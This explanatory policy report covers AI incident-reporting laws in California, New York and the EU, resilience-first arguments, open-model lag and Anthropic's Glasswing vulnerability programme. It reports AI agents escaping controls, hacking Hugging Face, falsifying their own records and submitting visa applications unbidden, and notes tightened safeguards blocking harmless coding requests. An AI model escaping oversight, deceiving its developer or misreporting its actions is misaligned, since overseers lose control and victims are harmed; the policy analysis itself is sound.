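In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will follow at the beginning of 2027. Both set a shorter reporting deadline than California's but, as Fischer and Presta explain, use essentially the same definition of an incident.

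The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The table summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident, as set out by DLA Piper (2025).

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
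|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the most urgent cases |
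| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report. A company has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

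Most of these definitions require that harm has already happened. California's bill was originally broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California under this part of the law. Few events could be a better warning, because the developer could not monitor or shut down the stolen copy. The EU's code treats such a theft as a reportable breach.

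California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered the false police tip, the 72 days it went unnoticed would not have counted against the deadline. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report an incident after it happens than one with good monitoring, unless another rule requires it to monitor for incidents.

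The recipients of incident reports also have very different powers. California's emergency office can alert other agencies, but SB 53 does not allow it to suspend a model. The EU's AI Office can use the Commission's powers to investigate a developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after those powers took effect.

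Individuals and other companies can also warn the AI Office, but their options are limited. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge, such as engineers and contractors, and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints that a developer has broken its duties for general-purpose models. A business attacked by an AI agent might therefore have the best evidence but no obvious way to report it.

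### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told state legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes the office as saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, because an office that receives a report of every minor breach may overlook an important one.

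Still, the attack came closer to the definition than Snow's answer suggests. Nobody was injured, which rules out most of the categories, but the category for deceiving the developer doesn't require an injury. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR's finding that agents had falsified some of their own records came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke. To count, the deception would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts could disagree about whether it did.

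Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a definition this narrow, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to report something.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the attack before the public found out, and that Anthropic had done the same for its own incident, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged OpenAI's account insufficient, Fischer and Presta report, and in October it asked both companies for more information.

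Whether OpenAI had to report the attack is disputed. The attack caused no death, no serious damage to infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) responded to the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, calling for stronger requirements to share information.

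A second dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official conceded that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to selected partners, which might support the Commission's case if OpenAI had offered it in the EU.

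The Commission may soon have to defend its view. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was studying the replies. If the Commission loses, developers will have little legal duty in Europe to report what their models do before release, when most of the 2026 incidents happened.

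### Washington's demand for disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has escaped its controls, but the White House has demanded such reports. After Anthropic disclosed in October that an agent had submitted visa applications, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then chose Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

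Developers have reason to cooperate, since the government showed in June that it could take a model offline. But a demand without a statute has no settled definition of an incident and no fixed penalty for failing to report one. A company could reasonably wonder whether "immediately" means as soon as it notices something strange or once it understands what happened.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies use "super intelligence" because an executive order directs them to replace "artificial intelligence" with it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices therefore apply to the AI agents of 2026, not only to a future system that surpasses humans.

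National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident is defined as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. No one has to be injured, so both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications would probably qualify.

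An attacker's use of a model would not count as a control incident. If someone tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A novice who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen has not caused a control incident either, because the model did what its user asked. The practices are much better suited to the risk of a system acting on its own than to the risk of deliberate misuse. Michael's reporting process could cover more, since the task force is also interested in jailbreaks.

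After an incident, the practices recommend keeping the model's weights, its logs and even the actions its controls rejected. People should verify the important facts, with help from AI models outside the family under investigation. Before restarting, the developer should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The developer should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, file any report the law requires, and then voluntarily give the government more details about incidents and near misses.

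These practices are voluntary, but a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a standard for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask why a company had not followed them.

### Making reports more useful

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI policy think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

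The earlier formula suggests how much reporting near misses could help. Suppose there are 100 precursors for each catastrophe and only two of them injure anyone. If companies report only those two, q is 2% and the chance that the catastrophe comes before any report is 33%. If they must also report near misses, and half of all precursors get reported, the chance falls to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the work of sorting through the extra reports. Without clear categories of severity, officials could take so long to assess 50 reports that the advantage would disappear.

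More reports would also create more legal risk for the companies that write them. A candid report describes which safeguard failed and when engineers first knew about it, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value this information as much as a safety researcher would. California's attorney general is already investigating the OpenAI attack, and the state suits against the company cite it. A lawyer might well advise the next developer to write as little as possible.

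GovAI would address this by testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. American aviation has used a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by promptly reporting it to a confidential system that NASA runs, as long as there was no accident or crime. The EU offers a much weaker assurance that reporting a serious incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. An AI safe harbour would need limits similar to those in aviation. If it shielded a company from compensating people its model had injured, it would weaken liability in the cases where liability works best.

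Someone also has to find out why an incident happened. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the EU nor the American states require such investigations. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever runs it. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that they had carried out the plan, and other companies would learn what went wrong.

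The US National Transportation Safety Board is a model for such investigations. It examines every civil aviation accident in the country, can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, and publishes its findings. It can't fine an airline or change a regulation, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. METR and Redwood Research had far less authority when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period starting in late June, even though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. An investigator with legal powers could have required OpenAI to provide evidence from May as well.

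In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab think that reports from frontier developers will miss too much. They point to a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No company had to train a new frontier model. Matias and Zhang would decide which systems to cover by how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they can operate, rather than by training compute.

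Matias and Zhang would also collect reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and run AI, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens to it after someone downloads it. This would cover many risks that grow with use, such as a fault in an agent that thousands of small businesses have installed. But it would include companies with much less money and expertise than OpenAI, so Matias and Zhang want to make reporting cheaper. They also want rules on conflicts of interest and common standards for describing and analysing incidents, because reports from different companies would otherwise be hard to compare.

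A deliberate attack with an open-weight model would be the hardest case for any of these systems. The attacker won't report it, and the first sign may be unusual activity on a victim's network. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It announced the breach on 16 July, but the public didn't learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. If the agents had been running on a stranger's computer, perhaps no one would have come forward.

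## Why do some argue that resilience should come first?

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic AI risk because it can work even if nobody learns which AI model an attacker used. For example, an email filter can still stop a fraudulent message, and a backup can still restore a hospital's records. Licences, tests and blocking orders work only if someone identifies the dangerous model and can control it.

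Researchers at RAND (2026), an American policy institute, also want resilience to be the central goal of AI policy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a competitive reason for resilience. He expects AI accidents to keep happening, so a country that handles them well could gain more from AI than the country that built the best models first.

### What a model cannot know

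In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe an attacker who wants to break into a large company by email. The attacker searches social media for employees who reveal a lot about themselves, asks a model to write each of them a persuasive message, and uses the passwords they give away to get in. A marketing team might ask for a very similar email. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, and the model has no access to that plan because it exists only in the attacker's own software.

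A developer could make its model refuse more of these requests, but it would then turn away honest marketers too. It could let the model read users' search histories to judge their intentions, but anyone who hijacked the model could then steal that data. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that better training will ever solve this problem. They still think developers should train models to refuse, because this slows down casual attackers, but they would rely mainly on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and trained staff. Security engineers developed these defences against human attackers, but the defences also work when a model writes the email.

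Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off when it tightened Fable 5's safeguards and blocked more harmless coding requests as a result.

The argument is weaker for pathogens. Students and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions about viruses as an attacker would, but very few people have a good reason to want complete instructions for making a virus more deadly. A developer can refuse that request without hindering many legitimate users. It can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, although an attacker could use several accounts or an open-weight model. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate defenses where people buy the materials and equipment.

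### When a restriction fails

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing for it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

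A restriction can also fail suddenly. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, control over access is lost. In the earlier formula for capability-triggered risk, restrictions limit k, the number of actors with access, while resilience lowers p, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe, even for actors nobody knows about. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, assuming that better defences would cut p from 0.1% to 0.01%.

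| Actors with access | Existing defences | Better defences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

If a leak increased the number of actors from 10 to 1,000, the chance would rise from 1% to 63% with existing defences. With a tenfold improvement in defences, it would reach only 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and such an improvement might be very hard to achieve.

The table also supports both restricting access and strengthening defences, since the chance is lowest when few actors have access and defences are strong. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that a government relying on restrictions tends to neglect its defences. They also worry that restrictions would leave many products dependent on the same few models, and therefore exposed to the same flaws.

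### Risks that nobody can measure in advance

A reliable estimate of a risk usually requires either records of similar events or a precise model of how the event comes about. Car insurers have the records, and poker players can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so these forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

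That much disagreement can reverse a decision. In the illustrative calculation for the Fable 5 suspension, the shutdown was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A forecaster who estimated a reduction of 1 point would support the shutdown, while one who estimated 0.01 points would oppose it. Kapoor and Narayanan think a democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

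But a government that can't estimate a risk also can't know that the risk is small. Whether it should wait for better evidence depends largely on whether it could recover from being wrong. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, took this into account when they compared four ways of governing new technologies:

- **Risk analysis** uses scientific evidence to estimate a danger and reduce it to an acceptable level before harm occurs. Their example is a new chemical, which a laboratory can test.
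- **Precaution** restricts an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Their example is modifying a flu virus to make it more contagious or harmful.
- **Liability** makes those responsible pay after an injury. Their example is a crash involving a self-driving car.
- **Resilience** limits the damage once something has gone wrong and speeds up recovery. Their example is artificial intelligence.

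A power company can become more resilient to storms by building a grid in which fewer customers lose power and by reconnecting those who do faster. A storm that cuts off 100,000 homes for 10 hours causes 1 million home-hours without power. Halving both the number of homes and the length of the outage would reduce the total to 250,000 home-hours.

Marchant and Stevens chose resilience for AI because they thought the danger from superintelligence was diffuse and distant and the benefits of AI were large. They suggested watching for early signs of real risks and building in "kill switches". Developers did detect many of the 2026 incidents before anyone suffered serious harm, but a kill switch can't stop a model that other people have already downloaded.

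They also accepted that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They put the flu research in that category because nobody could retrieve an escaped virus. By the same reasoning, an AI model that could guide a novice through making such a virus belongs in that category too, wherever AI in general belongs. ASU College of Law, where both scholars worked, summarises their position as using resilience to reduce reliance on risk analysis and precaution, but not to replace them entirely.

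### Four groups of measures

Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens do. They include measures that make harm less likely after a shock such as the sudden release of a powerful open-weight model. Their 2025 essay sorts the options into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Would still help |
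| Build knowledge and expertise | Fund research on AI risks, hire technical staff in government, require transparency from developers | Would still help |
| Prepare for particular dangers | Set up early warning systems, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, encourage software developers to use AI for defence | Would still help |
| Spread AI and its oversight more widely | Support competition and open models, give defenders access to AI, have several regulators | Could make AI harder to control |

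They hope that people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on measures that would help either way. They would pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course.

Putting resilience first would still place duties on AI companies, because several of these measures apply to developers. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that resilience, unlike limits on releases, does not impose costs on those companies. That is true of better hospital security, which the hospital or the taxpayer pays for instead. Liability would shift more of the cost to the developer whose product created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026) that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

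*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. Some of the systems that need to withstand AI failures will therefore depend on AI themselves.

### Following an attack from start to finish

People can favour resilience and still support controls on models. Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on licensing, and Lennart Heim, who defended compute thresholds, both worked with Bernardi on the 2024 paper on adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing whether the capability exists or who can use it. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions, and cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

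Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. They illustrate the later stages with spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to chosen people. In the use stage, a criminal uses a widely available model to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when someone falls for a message and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact follows when the criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people eventually die as a result.

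Controls on the model act before the criminal has it. Adaptation offers three further chances to prevent or reduce the harm:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make prosecution a credible threat.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
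- **Remedy** limits what follows from a successful break-in. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, and the government can discourage weapons engineers from taking their unwritten know-how to the buyer.

If each of these halved the danger independently, the three together would leave an eighth of it (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But one capable model might weaken several at once, for example by writing a convincing message to the employee and another to the colleague who has to approve the request.

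Bernardi and colleagues also consider a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid. Both would be just as useful if a storm or a faulty AI system caused the blackout, so they are easier to justify when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to generate ideas and do not claim that each measure would work. They define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check the results, and they warn that this process can be slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They therefore recommend that AI companies release new models in stages, a capability-side measure that allows more time for the use-side ones.

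### Slow adoption does not slow attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, Thompson agreed that AI's effects on jobs had so far been gradual, but he thought its cyber and biological dangers justified extraordinary government action.

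They replied that their views on jobs and misuse rest on separate arguments. AI has not caused mass unemployment because firms must first build products and reorganise workplaces. Attackers can skip most of that process, so the argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares. A country with low unemployment may therefore still be vulnerable to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a successful attack would not show that millions of people are about to lose their jobs.

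The slow adoption that protects jobs is a problem for resilience because it also delays the defences. Most defenders are organisations, and a hospital, for example, needs money, staff and testing before it can use AI to secure its network. Some critics also reject the economic argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly.

### Which interventions count as extraordinary?

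Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features. The first is that it restricts an activity because officials expect harm, not because harm has occurred. The second is that it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. The third is that it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

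The suspension of Fable 5, a month after the essay came out, had all three features. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would have the first two, but Congress would have approved the power and set limits on it. California's SB 53 would rank much lower because it mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some measures aimed at capabilities. They consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time to prepare. The executive order that Trump signed in June set up reviews of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard export controls on chips as modest, but doubt that they can keep dangerous capabilities from attackers for more than a few months.

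Those who put resilience first cite the history of encryption to support their caution. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in access for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. They argue that nuclear weapons were easier to control because making them requires enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

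Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has invested little in resilience. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is reasonable long-run advice, but a government choosing a strategy today has to work with its existing institutions.

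### The precedent of bug-finding tools

The main historical evidence in the May essay comes from software that finds security flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would reach each part of the program. If a program crashes only on one particular 32-bit number, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding it, but a symbolic execution engine may be able to calculate it directly.

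Kapoor and Narayanan write that these tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone could download them. The tools nevertheless became an important part of cyber defence, without governments needing to restrict them. Organisations that defend software paid for much of their development, and defenders could often use them more effectively than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

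Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the internet's early years, computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They accept that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm. But these examples are of little use in judging the harm from publishing bug-finding tools. The best-known of these teenagers, a Canadian called Mafiaboy, took down Yahoo and other sites in 2000 by flooding them with traffic, which does not require finding a new flaw in the victim's software.

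For AI to follow this precedent, defenders would need access to the best models at least as early as attackers. They would also have to repair flaws quickly and almost completely. Suppose that an AI tool can find 20 flaws in a hospital's network, and that staff have a 95% chance of fixing each one before an attacker tries it. If the repairs are independent, the chance that at least one flaw remains is:

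1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If each repair had a 99% chance of success, this would fall to 18%. An attacker would still have to find the remaining flaw and get past any other defences. But a large software company could come much closer to 99% than a school or a small town's water utility. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. They propose paying experts to find flaws there, as technology companies already do for their own products.

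The biggest difference between fuzzers and AI agents may be how much of the attack they can carry out. A fuzzer reports a crash, and someone with considerable skill then has to turn it into a working attack. AI agents can increasingly do that step themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into AISI's Zero Energy network on every attempt. The fuzzer precedent therefore supports giving defenders powerful tools more than giving everyone a system that can complete an attack alone. It also comes from software, where a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, which nobody can do with a new vaccine.

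By September, Kapoor and Narayanan considered it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and they called for urgent action. They admitted that they had underestimated how fast cyber capabilities could improve, paid too little attention to risks during development and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they had called restrictions on cyber capabilities counterproductive unless the balance changed, so if it does change, their reasoning would allow temporary limits on access while defenders catch up. They had already conceded in May that such limits might help in the short run, but they thought open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

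## How long do defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads?

A restriction that holds for only a few months can still be useful if defenders prepare in that time. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available.

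Toner was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and training models to refuse harmful requests. Toner thinks each of these measures may have a place. But she objects to the goal of indefinitely preventing a capability from spreading, because she thinks the attempt would fail and would require more and more surveillance.

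### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy with a frontier target covers the best models at the time, whatever they can do. One with a fixed-capability target covers any model that reaches a set level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A government can watch the few companies that can afford to train the best models, but a set level of danger becomes cheaper to reach every year, so the number of developers to watch grows. This is also why fixed compute thresholds become outdated.

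Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks export controls face the same problem: they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

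Some people reply that the frontier is still what matters, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner agrees this will sometimes work and counts it as one way to use the buffer. The newest model helps more with finding a weakness than with getting thousands of organisations to repair it.

### Two ways to gain time

Adaptation succeeds only if:

delay before starting + time to put the defence in place < time from warning to wide access

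Suppose a warning comes six months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. A water company that needs three months to secure its network will be ready in time if it starts within three months of the warning. A defence that takes a year will be late even if work starts on the day of the warning.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay wide access with limited, targeted restrictions. She approves of the usual practice, in which companies keep their newest models closed and comparable open models follow months or years later. The second is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon.

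Earlier warnings are also less certain. Toner believed in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. In May that year, Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) treated this as a sign that freely downloadable models would soon be able to do the same. Yet the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect. Officials who spend heavily in response to such a warning may be acting too soon, but waiting for proof could use up most of the buffer.

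### How far behind are open models?

A capability can spread through theft or a careless developer, but the easiest route to measure is the release of an open-weight model that matches an earlier closed one. Adler's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months for the period since January 2026.

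For hacking, the best evidence comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

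That range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks. In The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even at release. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them.

The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. On the same basis, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. For tasks that the open models can do reliably, an attacker with a fixed budget can therefore try far more targets than before.

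In July, American and British government testers examined a newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They used a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

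The lag is therefore likely to vary. AISI warned against using its figure of four to seven months to predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of whether defenders can use a head start. The company gave the model to defenders but announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not release it to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

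Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

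In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Both figures count flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

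Some partners could fix their own products quickly. Mozilla found and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Customers of a separate Anthropic security tool, which used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were working on their own code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

The open-source figures are much less encouraging. Anthropic itself scanned open-source software with Mythos Preview and its other models, and published a running count. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update that month and from totals preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

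| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%. But the backlog tripled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over these months while maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

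The delay begins before a maintainer hears about a flaw. Outside security firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of the possible flaws by November. They judged 94% of those to be real, but they and Anthropic did not have enough staff to report them all. Maintainers were overloaded too, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had fixed, out of 530 serious ones reported by then. The average for all 530 must be longer, since the slowest cases were still open.

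### How bad are the numbers?

The security company VulnCheck considers Glasswing a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) reported the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The count rose by only 15 in the two months to November.

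The ledger is probably incomplete. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes, and VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work. VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure of how quickly maintainers respond, though at 12% it is still low.

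Even that percentage is uncertain. Anthropic sent almost two thirds of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some describe problems that aren't real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. If many projects had similar results, the real backlog would be smaller than it looks, but maintainers would have spent much of their time on false alarms.

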